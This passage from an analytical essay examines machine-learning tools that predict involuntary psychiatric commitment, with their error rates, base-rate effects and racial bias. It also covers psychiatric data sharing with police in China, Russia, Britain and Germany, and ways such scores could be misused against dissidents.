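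Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. To prevent coercion, the researchers suggest helping flagged patients write a crisis plan or giving them more outpatient care. Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention* quotes Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, as saying the algorithm "cannot replace clinical assessment". Offering patients unnecessary help after 192 discharges would do modest harm. But if a hospital used the same flags to decide whom to detain, it would 192 times lock up a patient who would otherwise have stayed out of involuntary care for at least six months.

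A version of the model that used only age, sex and diagnoses reached an AUROC of just 0.64, so diagnosis explains little of who gets committed. The full model's strongest predictors included detention during an earlier voluntary stay and coercion because of danger to self or others, both of which record what staff had already done to the patient. If staff had used coercion improperly, the model would learn from those records too.

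The word "police" in the notes was another strong predictor, ranked ninth in the supplement. Perfalk and colleagues think it indicates severe illness, because police often become involved when a patient is aggressive or suicidal. That is a sensible reading of Danish hospital notes, but the model used only how prominent the word was, and the word can also appear because the patient was arrested at a protest or had complained about an officer.

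The word had little influence. It contributed about half as much as the top predictor, "ECT" (electroconvulsive therapy), and about as much as many others. The ranking does not show whether a mention of the police raised or lowered a given patient's score. Someone reading a flag could not easily tell how much the word had contributed to it.

### Why a Dutch model looks more accurate

A model from the Netherlands appears to perform far better. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) reports a precision, or positive predictive value, of 0.91. About nine in ten of the model's flags were right, compared with fewer than four in ten in Denmark. It identified just over half of the episodes of compulsory care sixty days ahead.

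Much of the difference probably comes from which patients the researchers included. The Dutch model's strongest predictor was an earlier episode of compulsory care. The Danish researchers excluded patients who had been involuntarily admitted in the previous two years, because staff already knew these patients were at risk and would tire of unnecessary alerts. When Perfalk and colleagues included them, the AUROC in the training data rose from 0.79 to 0.91, and the base rate roughly tripled, from 3.8% to 12.2% of discharges. Both changes make a flag more likely to be right, but many of the additional correct flags are for patients staff already know are at risk.

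Precision also depends on the base rate. If half the patients in a sample are cases, a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% will be right in 91% of its flags. If 4.6% are cases, as in the Danish test, the same model with the same threshold will be right in 33%. A model with a precision of 0.91 may therefore be no better than the Danish one, and the two published figures are not enough to determine which is more accurate.

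A British model, described in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022), shows the same problem. It continuously estimated patients' risk of a crisis over the next 28 days. Its AUROC was 0.797, which sounds similar to the Danish result, but its precision averaged only 0.159 across possible thresholds. At that average, roughly five out of six alerts would be false.

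### Screening a whole population

Hospitals use these models on existing patients, but a government looking for dangerous people might want to run one on everybody. Suppose it screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are real cases, with the Danish model's sensitivity of 39% and specificity of 97%.

- The model flags 39% of the 1,000 real cases, which is 390 people.
- It also flags 3% of the other 999,000, which is 29,970 people.
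- Of the 30,360 people flagged, 390 are real cases, or about 1.3%.

It also misses 610 of the 1,000. For half of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only 390 of the 999,000. That would require a specificity of about 99.96%, far higher than that of any tool described here.

A person flagged by the screening is still about 13 times as likely as the average person to be a real case. That might justify sending the 30,360 flagged people a letter offering an appointment, but it could not justify detaining them, because almost 99 in 100 would be detained by mistake.

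The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the hospital, which is unlikely. Most people have no psychiatric notes, so many of the model's 1,828 predictors would be empty. The model might then flag fewer people by mistake but miss more real cases. The developers could lower the threshold to compensate, but that would produce more false alarms. Only testing the model on the population in question would show the net effect.

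### Moving a model to another hospital

A risk tool can become much less accurate even when it moves between two psychiatric hospitals. A Dutch team led by Vincent Menger trained models to predict violence on the ward from clinical notes at two sites. HealthExec's *Machine learning can flag violent patients before they strike* reports AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.764 when the team tested each model on patients from its own site. The figures fell to 0.722 and 0.643 on the other site's notes.

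In the weaker of the two exchanges, the model flagged 93% of violent patients but also 87% of those who were not violent (a specificity of 13%), according to *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*. This makes it nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. Both sites were in the same country and their staff wrote in the same language, though they may have described patients differently. The team could probably have found a better threshold for the new site, but only by collecting outcomes there first.

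Perfalk and colleagues expect their model to do worse in another hospital, and they recommend retraining it on local records. Its accuracy was also slightly lower on data recorded longer after the training period. Retraining would solve the accuracy problem, but the model would then be trained on local decisions about whom to commit instead of Danish ones, and in some places people are committed for political reasons.

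A similar problem arises when a tool developed for one social group is used on another in the same country. Gooding and Maker give the example of courts applying a tool built with data from non-Indigenous offenders to Indigenous ones. The score looks equally precise for both groups, although nobody may have checked whether it means the same thing for each.

### Who bears the errors?

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of patients. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, a 2026 study by Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, tested an early-warning model called PRIME at a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada. Each day, PRIME estimated whether a patient would be involved in an incident, such as self-harm or violence, within the next 24 hours. Its overall AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.83 on records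 from 2024 covering 900 patients.

| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 0.84 | 38% |
| Patients of other racial identities | 0.81 | 27% |
| First Nations patients | 0.80 | 16% |
| Black patients | 0.69 | 16% |

PRIME thus missed 84% of the incidents involving Black patients, compared with 62% of those involving white patients, so Black patients who needed help were less likely to be flagged. This low sensitivity does not establish that PRIME also wrongly flagged Black patients more often, which is the error people usually fear from a biased risk tool, but the two problems can occur together. The low AUROC means that, across all thresholds, PRIME was worse at distinguishing risky days from safe ones for Black patients than for white patients.

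The 2024 data included only 73 Black patients and 19 First Nations patients, so these figures are rough. Dolatabadi and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards the groups with more data. Including race among its 40 inputs did not prevent the gap.

PRIME still did much better overall than the hospital's existing seven-item checklist, which had an AUROC of 0.61. The comparison was a little unfair to the checklist, which was designed to predict aggression, not self-harm. The study was also retrospective, and staff never saw PRIME's predictions, so it cannot show whether alerts would have prevented any incidents. The same is true of the Danish test.

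The data used to train a model can already be biased. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* warns that it can reflect unequal access to care and racial profiling in police admissions. If police take Black people to hospital in situations where they would leave white people alone, the records will associate being Black with emergencies, even if the two groups are equally ill.

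Clinicians' own risk ratings can also have this problem. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024), a team in Toronto, studied such ratings. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that, compared with patients who admitted themselves, those who arrived with police were twice as likely to be rated high-risk and then not be involved in any violence. Some of these ratings may have been accurate, because staff who expect violence may act to prevent it. But the researchers were concerned that clinicians were treating the police escort itself as a sign of danger.

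For a patient like Adrian Schoolcraft, who had accused the police department whose officers brought him in, the police escort is evidence of a dispute with the police and does little to predict violence. A model trained to imitate clinicians' ratings would learn to copy their reaction to the escort. A model trained on records of actual violence could learn to give the escort less weight, if staff recorded incidents the same way for all patients, however they arrived.

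## Where do police already use mental health data to predict danger?

Clinicians sometimes treat a police escort as a sign that a patient is dangerous, and in some countries police also receive information from psychiatric records. China's national register of severe mental disorders includes danger ratings for millions of patients, and local officials and police act on these ratings. Since March 2025, Russian doctors have had to send data to the police on psychiatric patients considered a danger to others. British officials have studied whether mental health data help predict murder, and Chinese universities have sought patents on AI systems that would rate people's risk. There is no public evidence that any police force commits people because of a machine-learned score. The systems in daily use rely mostly on checklists and officials' opinions of a person.

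### China's register

The register began as a health programme, but according to *Existing public health surveillance systems for mental health in China*, the government launched it in December 2004 out of concern for social harmony and stability. The programme first registered people with four psychotic illnesses, in one urban and one rural area of each of 30 provinces. A nationwide online system followed in August 2011 and covers six diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and psychosis caused by epilepsy. Hospitals, community health centres and village clinics report cases to it.

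The register held nearly 4.3 million people in 2014, according to *China's Reward Policy for Family Care of Persons With Serious Mental Illness*. By the end of 2020 it held 6.43 million, a figure cited in *Influencing factors of the participation of patients with severe mental disorders* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of the eastern city of Wuxi.

Chinese psychiatrists must rate patients with schizophrenia on a six-level danger scale, as *Risk factors for violent behaviors in patients with schizophrenia* notes.

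| Level | What the patient has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the things below |
| 1 | Made verbal threats or shouted, without breaking anything |
| 2 | Damaged property, only at home, and stopped when persuaded |
| 3 | Damaged property in any place, and did not stop when persuaded |
| 4 | Kept attacking property or people in any place, and did not stop when persuaded (self-harm and suicide attempts also count) |
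| 5 | Used a weapon against someone, or committed arson or caused an explosion |

The scale has no weights and gives no probability. It describes past behaviour, and officials treat that description as a forecast. Nobody has published a positive predictive value for it the way researchers have for the Danish commitment model, so it is unclear how many people at level 3 would go on to hurt anyone. Level 4 also combines danger to self and danger to others, so a patient who has only ever harmed herself can get the same rating as one who attacks strangers.

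The scale's written criteria leave little room for punishing opinions. Someone who merely criticises the government belongs at level 0, and shouting at an official should not raise the rating above 1. But the rating depends on who reports the incident, often the police. In Wuxi, Li and colleagues checked harmful incidents against local police records. They defined these incidents as breaches of China's public security law too minor to be crimes, and that law covers disturbing public order as well as violence.

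Nationally, 1.3% of registered patients, or about 56,000 people, were at level 3 or above in 2014. *Cross-sectional study of mental health related knowledge and attitudes* puts the share in Guangzhou at about 2%, or nearly 1,000 of the 50,000 people on the city's register. In Wuxi, 7.2% of patients (2,008 of 27,977) had a record of violent or harmful behaviour. The Wuxi figure is probably higher because it covers anything in a patient's file, while the others may describe patients' condition at the latest assessment, rather than because Wuxi's patients are more dangerous.

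### How people get onto the register

The register's forms show what officials can learn from it. Several appear in 辽宁省市场监督管理局's *精神障碍患者全程信息化管理规范* (2024), a draft standard for managing psychiatric patients' data in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. The province was still inviting comments on the draft, but many of its forms copy national ones.

One way onto the register is through a survey of neighbours. Trained surveyors read out a list of nine signs and ask local people whether anyone they know has ever shown any of them. The signs include a past stay in a psychiatric ward, going out naked in public and attempting suicide. They also include becoming very suspicious and believing that others are out to harm them, and becoming overexcited, talkative and inclined to make trouble. After a single "yes", the surveyor can record the person's name and address. A psychiatrist must then confirm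 a severe disorder, rule it out or mark the case for further checks, so a neighbour's report alone should not put anyone on the register.

Hospitals also add patients to the system. For each new case, the doctor fills in a card with the diagnosis, medication, family history, danger rating and any dangerous behaviour. The doctor also ticks who brought the patient in, with the police as one option. The past danger rating must reflect the patient's worst behaviour since falling ill. A man who attacked someone with a knife at 20 and has been calm for thirty years would therefore keep a past rating of 5, although separate forms record his current level.

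Normally only the six diagnoses qualify, but if a patient was committed for having harmed others or being at risk of doing so, their details go on the card whatever the diagnosis. These patients also go straight into community follow-up. Others can refuse follow-up but stay in the database. In Wuxi, 2,233 people had refused, and Li and colleagues could still analyse their records. Some of those interviewed said they feared that information would leak or damage their children's schooling or marriage prospects.

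Doctors have strong reasons to report cases. In the city of Chongqing, 重庆市人民代表大会常务委员会's *重庆市精神卫生条例* (2024), a mental health regulation in force since 1 March 2025, requires psychiatric hospitals to enter confirmed cases in the register and inform the patient's local government. Doctors involved in failing to report a case can get a warning or, in serious cases, lose the right to practise for six months to a year, or permanently. As safeguards, the regulation also requires diagnoses to rest on a person's mental health, officials to protect patients' privacy, and hospitals to correct the register if a second diagnosis or an expert assessment does not confirm a severe disorder. The correction depends on the quality of the second opinion, and police have sometimes chosen the psychiatrist who gives it, as Mr Li's case showed.

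### What local officials and police do with the ratings

Local orders show most clearly how police use the register. Pingqiao, a district of the central Chinese city of Xinyang, set out its rules in 信阳市平桥区人民政府办公室's *信阳市平桥区关于进一步加强严重精神障碍患者管理救助工作实施方案* (2025). The order implements a 2025 policy from the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees the police and courts. The order's stated goal is to "control the people" and have "no incidents".

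Each registered patient in Pingqiao has a watch team of five: a township official, a police officer, a village official, a local doctor and the patient's guardian. At every follow-up, someone must assess how dangerous the patient is. Stable patients get a visit or call at least every three months, and unstable ones at least every two weeks. Officials are supposed to monitor in real time whether patients take their medicine, where they go and how their mood changes, though the order gives no method. Police, health, justice and welfare offices exchange information about patients every month.

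Some patients are priority cases, each with an individual file and plan. Grounds for this include a danger rating of 3 or above and a history of serious violence or a suicide attempt. Patients can also become priority cases for reasons that have little to do with violence, such as refusing follow-up, lacking a reliable guardian, living in the district temporarily or being on a police watch list. The order does not limit why police may have listed someone. A registered patient with a danger rating of 0 could therefore get the same attention as one with a rating of 5.

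The ratings can also lead to commitment. If an unstable patient has endangered others or might do so, local officials must help the guardian take the patient to a designated hospital. If the guardian obstructs this, the police take the patient instead. China's Mental Health Law already allows commitment for danger to others, so the order does not create a new legal ground. But the officer who brings the patient in may belong to the watch team that judged the patient unstable, and the hospital also receives that team's account.

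Payments to families and penalties for officials both encourage caution. Under a national policy from 2016, poor families caring for a high-risk patient receive at least 200 yuan a month if the patient commits no offence. The policy defines high risk partly by the danger rating and partly by what police and the local community think. *China’s Reward Policy for Family Care of Persons With Serious Mental Illness* supports the payments but warns that some families may lock up or chain their relatives to keep them out of trouble. Under the Pingqiao order, officials face public criticism, summonses and special supervision if their failings lead to a serious incident. The order sets no comparable penalty for sending someone to hospital needlessly, so officials who are unsure about a patient have an incentive to choose the hospital.

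There is a good case for some kind of register. In 2014 only 24.3% of registered patients regularly took medication, and 35.8% had regular follow-up. Pingqiao budgets 1.4 million yuan a year for the hospital bills of patients who cannot pay them, and Chongqing's regulation provides for free antipsychotic drugs. Supporters also cite figures from the early programme, in which the crime rate among patients fell from 1.5% in January 2006 to 0 in April 2011. A rate of exactly zero suggests incomplete records or rounding, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the programme. Even so, more treatment probably did prevent some violence, and health workers could provide it without updating the police every month.

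### Is there any AI in the register?

The Liaoning draft describes fairly simple software. It would keep unstable patients in a separate database and send alerts about them to psychiatrists and follow-up workers. A simple rule is enough to do this, because a worker has already classed the patient as unstable.

Some of the people designing these systems also work on machine learning. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to predict violence among hospital patients with schizophrenia. Liaoning's provincial mental health centre, which led the study, also helped draft the data standard, and 14 of the study's 16 authors appear to be among the standard's drafters. This overlap shows that the same experts can draft data standards and build predictive models, but not that they have connected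 the two, and the model concerns patients already on a ward. Chongqing's regulation encourages the use of AI in mental health care without mentioning prediction.

The register holds diagnoses, danger ratings, police incidents and hospital stays for millions of people, which would be suitable data for training a model. But the danger rating would make a poor outcome label because it partly reflects whom the police reported.

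### Chinese patents for predicting unrest

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, has described a series of patents, mostly from 2025, for more ambitious systems. The designs typically combine street cameras, social media posts and notes from "grid workers", who are usually paid to watch a few streets and report problems through an app. An AI model would then alert the authorities to trouble.

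Guizhou Normal University's design, from August 2025, would use OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool" to predict "social governance incidents", a broad term that can include unrest. The model would receive reports on a person's "personality traits", long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". It would also use serious mental illness, a criminal record, drug abuse and tense family relationships to assess how dangerous the person is. The patent does not specify how to measure negative cultural influences.

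Ordinary forensic tools also treat serious mental illness as a risk factor, and doing so is not absurd in itself. But the HCR-20 estimates violence, which researchers can check against convictions or hospital records, whereas this system would predict "social governance incidents", which could include a fight, a strike or a crowd outside a government office. If the outcome label mixes these, no one can tell from a high score whether a person is predicted to stab a neighbour or organise a protest.

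There is also no sign that OpenAI took part in this. The company has blocked individual users in China since 2024, but businesses there can still use its models through Microsoft's cloud service. The China Media Project thinks Chinese developers are more likely to choose domestic models, partly because sending surveillance data to an American company could leak it.

A second design, from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, specifically targets petitioners, people like those whom Chinese police have often committed. Cameras and noise sensors would monitor places where citizens meet officials, and the system would alert police when a visitor's voice or face suggested strong emotion. It would add "life observations" from outside the building. A person would count as high risk for any of these reasons:

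- posting inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
- having no steady job for over a year
- having no social security
- being homeless
- not leaving home for seven days or more

Several of these could be signs of depression or poverty, and a social worker might reasonably want to know about them, but none is good evidence that someone will be violent. A petitioner who lost her home and job in the dispute she is complaining about would meet two of the criteria for that reason alone. She might well be upset when she met the officials responsible, which would also set off the emotion sensors.

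A patent is weak evidence of what police do. An inventor can apply for one without building a working product, finding a customer or testing whether its predictions are accurate. Chinese universities and companies may also file patents because the government's "AI+" policy, announced in 2024, promotes the use of AI across society. The China Media Project itself says full deployment remains an open question. The two designs still show that some institutions consider mental illness and petitioning suitable inputs for an AI warning system, and were willing to say so in a public document.

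### Russia

Russia's system depends on doctors' disclosures rather than a score. In April 2024, Meduza's *Russia’s Health Ministry introduces bill allowing law enforcement access to medical records* described a draft law that the Health Ministry had written at the request of the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. Doctors could already monitor patients with severe, long-lasting mental disorders. The draft would extend this monitoring to people "prone to committing socially dangerous acts" and let police obtain their medical information without their consent. Police would then be expected to monitor these people to prevent crimes and lesser offences. The draft also covered people dependent on alcohol or drugs.

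The duty to share data took effect on 1 March 2025. According to The Insider's *Diagnosis as denunciation*, it applies to patients with mental disorders who are deemed a "danger to others", and human rights activists fear that security forces will use it to obtain sensitive details about other vulnerable groups. Before this, investigators and courts could request confidential medical information for a case or trial. The new rule is preventive, so police can learn about patients who are not suspected of a particular crime.

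"Socially dangerous" is an old phrase in Russian law, and Soviet courts applied it to people who had typed leaflets. The current rule does not mention political views, and the Health Ministry said that only a small proportion of people with mental disorders are dangerous. Much will depend on who decides which patients are dangerous. The Insider expects many doctors to protect their patients' confidentiality, as some Soviet doctors did, but patients cannot know in advance whether their own doctor will.

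The Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor, may gain much wider access to data. Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025) reported in mid-December that a parliamentary committee had approved an amendment that would allow the service to take free copies of any organisation's database from 1 April 2026 if it needed the information for its work. Parliament was due to consider the bill on 18 December. The FSB already had free access to state bodies' databases but generally needed a court decision to obtain other organisations' data.

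In the committee's version, the FSB could copy an organisation's database on an order from its head, a deputy or the head of a regional office. Officers would have to destroy the copies after use and could face penalties for misusing them. The amendment does not single out medical records, but it would apply to organisations with databases, which include private clinics. Whole databases are more useful than single files for training a model. The amendment does not require the FSB to train one, and there is no public evidence that it has done so with psychiatric data.

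### Britain

The British government has studied mental health data as a way to predict homicide. The Ministry of Justice began its Homicide Prediction Project in January 2023, at the request of the prime minister's office, to find out which facts in government and police records best predict who will kill someone. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about the project through freedom of information requests.

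Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The data included "health markers" covering mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". Police often learn such things when someone calls for help, so a woman who rang them during a suicidal crisis could have had a marker in the data without ever being a suspect.

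Statewatch and the ministry disagree about whose data the ministry used. Statewatch points out that the police data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. When The Guardian reported on the project in April 2025, the ministry replied that the project was for research only and used data on convicted offenders. Both could be true if the police handed over a broad set of records and the analysts kept only those of people with convictions, but that wouldn't explain why the ministry needed the other records. The documents also mention "future operationalisation", so at least some officials had a use beyond research in mind.

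Murder is so rare that even a good model would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 people in a group of 500,000 will kill someone, a model with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% would be right in only about 3 of every 1,000 flags. Probation officers might use such a flag to decide whose file to read again, but it would not justify detaining anyone.

The ministry does use another prediction system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys). Judges see its results when sentencing, and the results also affect prison categories and release. The ministry's own research found that OASys predictions were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones.

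Two other British schemes put police and mental health staff in the same team. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, founded in 2006, deals with people who obsessively write to or approach politicians and members of the royal family. Police officers and National Health Service (NHS) clinicians assess how worrying each person is, and they may ask local services to treat those who seem ill. The vulnerability support hubs do similar work for counter-terrorism police, assessing people who may have mental health problems. Medact, a campaign group of health workers, has criticised the hubs for mixing care with surveillance.

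Both schemes rely on professional judgement, not an algorithm. The threat centre can get treatment for seriously ill people other services have missed, and it protects politicians from real attacks. But some of the people it deals with have a grievance against the state, and staff must decide whether a hundred angry letters are a symptom of mental illness or an unanswered complaint. Chinese psychiatrists faced the same question when they diagnosed "litigation mania". British courts and newspapers can examine the staff's mistakes, but this can take years, as Gustl Mollath's case showed in Germany.

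### Germany

In December 2024 a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, and a month later a man with a history of psychiatric treatment killed two people in a park in Aschaffenburg. After the first attack Carsten Linnemann, general secretary of the Christian Democrats (CDU), called for a register of mentally ill people who might become violent. In 2025, after both attacks, the interior ministers of the German states called for police, health services and other authorities to share more information about such people.

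The governing parties in the state of Hesse proposed a narrower rule that year. Psychiatric hospitals would have to notify the authorities when they discharged a patient who had been committed as a danger to others and might become dangerous again without further treatment. This would cover far fewer people than a general register. Doctors would still have to predict who might become dangerous, and a doctor who stayed silent about a patient who later killed someone would face much harsher criticism than one who reported ten harmless patients. Psychiatrists also object that people may avoid treatment if they think the hospital will talk to the police. If enough people did, the rule could increase the danger to others.

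### AI companies

People also reveal their mental state to chatbots, and the companies that run them can pass conversations to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy.

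This policy became a public controversy after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. After the attack, Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

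Critics had a strong argument, since a warning might have given police a chance to intervene, but the decision was harder at the time than it looks now. Many people write violent fiction, describe intrusive thoughts or vent about someone they hate, and very few of them attack anyone. Loosening the criteria will add more of these people to the reports police receive. A doctor knows the patient and has a duty of confidentiality, while a company reviewer may have only the text. The officer who receives the report may then have to decide whether to take a stranger to hospital because of it.

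## How could a risk score be turned against dissidents?

Nobody has documented a state committing a dissident because of an AI score, so any account of how it could happen has to combine evidence from different settings. Some of the steps have occurred in psychiatry without a score, while others have occurred with a score outside psychiatry, where the people flagged lost their jobs or were sent to immigration detention or prison camps. Officials could combine the seven routes below.

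| Route | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated outcome label | A model learns from past political commitments | Projected; researchers have found racial disparities in commitment records |
| Proxies for activism | Ordinary facts stand in for political activity | Documented in Turkish military dismissals; projected for commitment |
| Lowered threshold | Officials change the software so that it recommends detention more often | Shown in US immigration detention; projected for commitment |
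| Widened definition of danger | Opinions or habits count as danger | Documented in psychiatry without a score, and in Xinjiang with one |
| Selective referral | Police send only critics to an honest tool | Documented without a score; projected with one |
| Justification afterwards | A score supports a decision officials have already taken | Alleged in Turkey; projected for commitment |
| Records that feed the next score | One commitment raises the risk of another | Shown in predictive policing; projected for commitment |

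### A contaminated label

A hypothetical district has 100,000 adults, 500 of them petitioners. In one year, ordinary psychiatric crises lead to 200 commitments, one of them of a petitioner, so petitioners are as likely as their neighbours to have such a crisis. Police also commit 49 other petitioners to stop them complaining.

| | People | Committed after a crisis | Committed to silence them | Recorded rate |
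|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioners | 500 | 1 | 49 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 199 | 0 | 0.2% |

The hospital records all 249 commitments in the same way. A model trained to predict commitment will learn that petitioners are fifty times as likely as other people to be committed. If the developers test it on records they set aside, the test will confirm this, because those records contain the same mixture of commitments.

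A crude model that flagged every petitioner and nobody else would be correct for 10% of the people it flagged, 40 times the base rate, and would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Measured against real crises, it would be correct for one person in 500, no better than picking names at random, with an AUROC of 0.50. A developer who knew nothing about the police practice would have good statistical reasons to keep petitioning as a predictor.

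The Danish model also learned from past commitments, and its code would work equally well on the imaginary district's records.

The example depends on police committing one petitioner in ten. If they had committed only one extra petitioner, the recorded rate would be 0.4%, which a model could easily fail to distinguish from chance. Russia's 84 known treatment orders in political cases since 2022 would probably be too few to influence a model trained on a national database of psychiatric admissions. This route is therefore most plausible for a local model in a place where police already commit critics often.

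No published study seems to have measured political bias in commitment records, but researchers have looked for racial bias. A 2022 American study, summarised in *Disparities in Mental Health Care*, found that Black and multiracial patients on one ward were more likely than white patients to have been admitted involuntarily, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The groups did not differ significantly in how often hospitals then petitioned a court or how often cases reached a hearing. A model trained on admissions would therefore learn a racial gap that a model trained on court hearings might not.

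*Maternal ethnicity, severe perinatal mental illness and involuntary admission*, a British study of mother and baby units, reached a less clear result. The odds of involuntary admission were 2.7 times as high for women from Black, Asian, mixed and other minority backgrounds as for White British women. After the researchers adjusted for psychosis and the need for an interpreter, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

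Perhaps these women were more often psychotic and doctors were responding to the illness. But if doctors diagnose psychosis too readily in some groups, adjusting for the diagnosis hides part of the bias. Another study in the American summary found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, although population surveys show the illness is equally common in both groups. Similarly, if local doctors diagnosed petitioners' persistent complaints as paranoia, adjusting for diagnosis would make the 49 commitments look medically justified.

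Clinical notes can also be biased. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* used a language model to find negative wording in notes on 29,005 patients and linked that wording to racial disparities in diagnosis. Black patients made up 41% of those diagnosed with schizophrenia and 29% of the other psychiatric patients.

### Why deleting a field may not help

Deleting the field that identifies petitioners does not solve the problem if another field is closely correlated with it. Suppose that in the past year police stopped or questioned 80% of the district's petitioners and 2% of everyone else. Of the 2,390 people with a recorded police contact, about 44 (1.8%) were committed, nearly nine times the rate among people without one. Without the petitioner field, the model loses some accuracy, but it still gives higher scores to most petitioners, and it now also gives them to 1,990 people who have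 never petitioned anyone.

A second proxy restores most of the lost information. Suppose that 80% of petitioners and 2% of other people have travelled to the capital, and that within each group travel is unrelated to police contact. About 360 people then have both a police contact and a trip on file, and 320 of them are petitioners. The commitment rate among all 360 is 8.9%, close to the original 10%. The developers could delete these fields too, but police contact also helps to identify real emergencies, so each deletion may make the model worse at identifying them.

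Signs of political activity are harder to remove from free text than from structured data. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites research in which language models showed bias against speakers of African American English. The models could react to the dialect even when the person's race wasn't stated. Notes about a petitioner could likewise reveal the petitioning by mentioning land, a demolished house and a dozen letters to the governor, even if they never used the word "petitioner".

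Political words can also have a real correlation with illness. *From collective memory to clinical cases* studied psychotic patients in Turkey whose delusions often involved state institutions, political leaders, foreign powers or secret organisations. A model trained on clinical notes on such patients might learn to associate mentions of the intelligence service with psychosis. The association would hold for those patients, but it would be badly wrong for a journalist whom the intelligence service was in fact following. The study warns clinicians against treating politics as pathology.

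Turkey also provides the best-documented case of a government scoring people on political proxies. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom it calls FETÖ. A navy admiral, Cihat Yaycı, designed the "FETÖ-Meter", an Excel spreadsheet rather than an AI tool, to find them among military officers. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) reproduces its criteria, which a pro-government journalist had published and Yaycı had confirmed.

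| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded ByLock, a messaging app | 4.0 |
| Donated to an organisation that the government dissolved by emergency decree | 3.0 |
| Belonged to a trade union or association that it dissolved | 2.0 |
| Had a relative who donated to a dissolved organisation | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Had an "abnormality" in their health records | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Planned a holiday before the coup attempt | 0.2 |
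| Graduated from military school with high marks | 0.1 to 0.2 |

One point led to a thorough investigation, two to suspension or dismissal, and three to dismissal. Membership of a disfavoured union was therefore enough to get someone dismissed. The maximum points for a health abnormality and a planned holiday were together enough for an investigation.

The navy unit that ran the spreadsheet collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. Yaycı said this was easy because a written request was enough. Daily Sabah (2018), a Turkish newspaper that approved of the spreadsheet, reported that the spreadsheet had helped authorities examine 810,000 serving and retired officers and their relatives.

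The FETÖ-Meter shows that a government can combine health records and union membership into one political score. Many of the officers it scored lost their jobs and some went to prison, but there is no sign that anyone was sent to a psychiatric hospital because of their score.

### Lower thresholds and wider definitions

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advises its officers on whether to detain migrants. The software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 2017, when ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The software then recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases, much as if ICE had set a threshold that almost everyone exceeded.

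Actual releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Hausman compared decisions made just before and just after the change, so a gradual trend probably doesn't explain the drop. Officers disagreed with the software only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose to release someone.

Evans and Koulish, the first outsiders to obtain ICE's risk assessment algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations. That year, a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to resume assessing people individually, according to a press release from the groups that had sued (ACLU, *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*).

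A health ministry could similarly lower the score at which a commitment tool raises an alert. Laws set the legal test for commitment, but they do not usually set this score. In the Danish test, flagging 20% of discharges instead of 5% would have increased the number of flags from about 300 to about 1,200. A lower threshold would apply to everyone, not just dissidents, but it would give officials a larger group of flagged people from which to choose whom to commit.

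Officials could also change what the tool is supposed to predict. Soviet courts and Chinese police treated speech as dangerous long before anyone calculated a score. Administrators in the Chinese region of Xinjiang later did something similar with software. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that they rated people as high, medium or low risk, often using a 100-point scale with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

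In one week of 2017, a police platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. The Xinjiang government says its surveillance is meant to stop terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group, which is hard to reconcile with a scale that deducts points for being Uyghur. The authorities sent the detainees to camps and prisons, not psychiatric hospitals.

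A risk assessment tool could adopt a psychiatric definition that is still unsettled. The American diagnostic manual describes an overvalued idea as an irrational belief that other people in the person's culture or subculture do not accept. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* reports criticism that this leaves out beliefs shared within violent groups, though some researchers think these beliefs are more likely to lead to attacks. A definition that included shared beliefs might help clinicians recognise someone whom people on an online forum were encouraging to kill. But it could also include members of an ordinary political movement, who share strong convictions too.

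### Honest tools and earlier decisions

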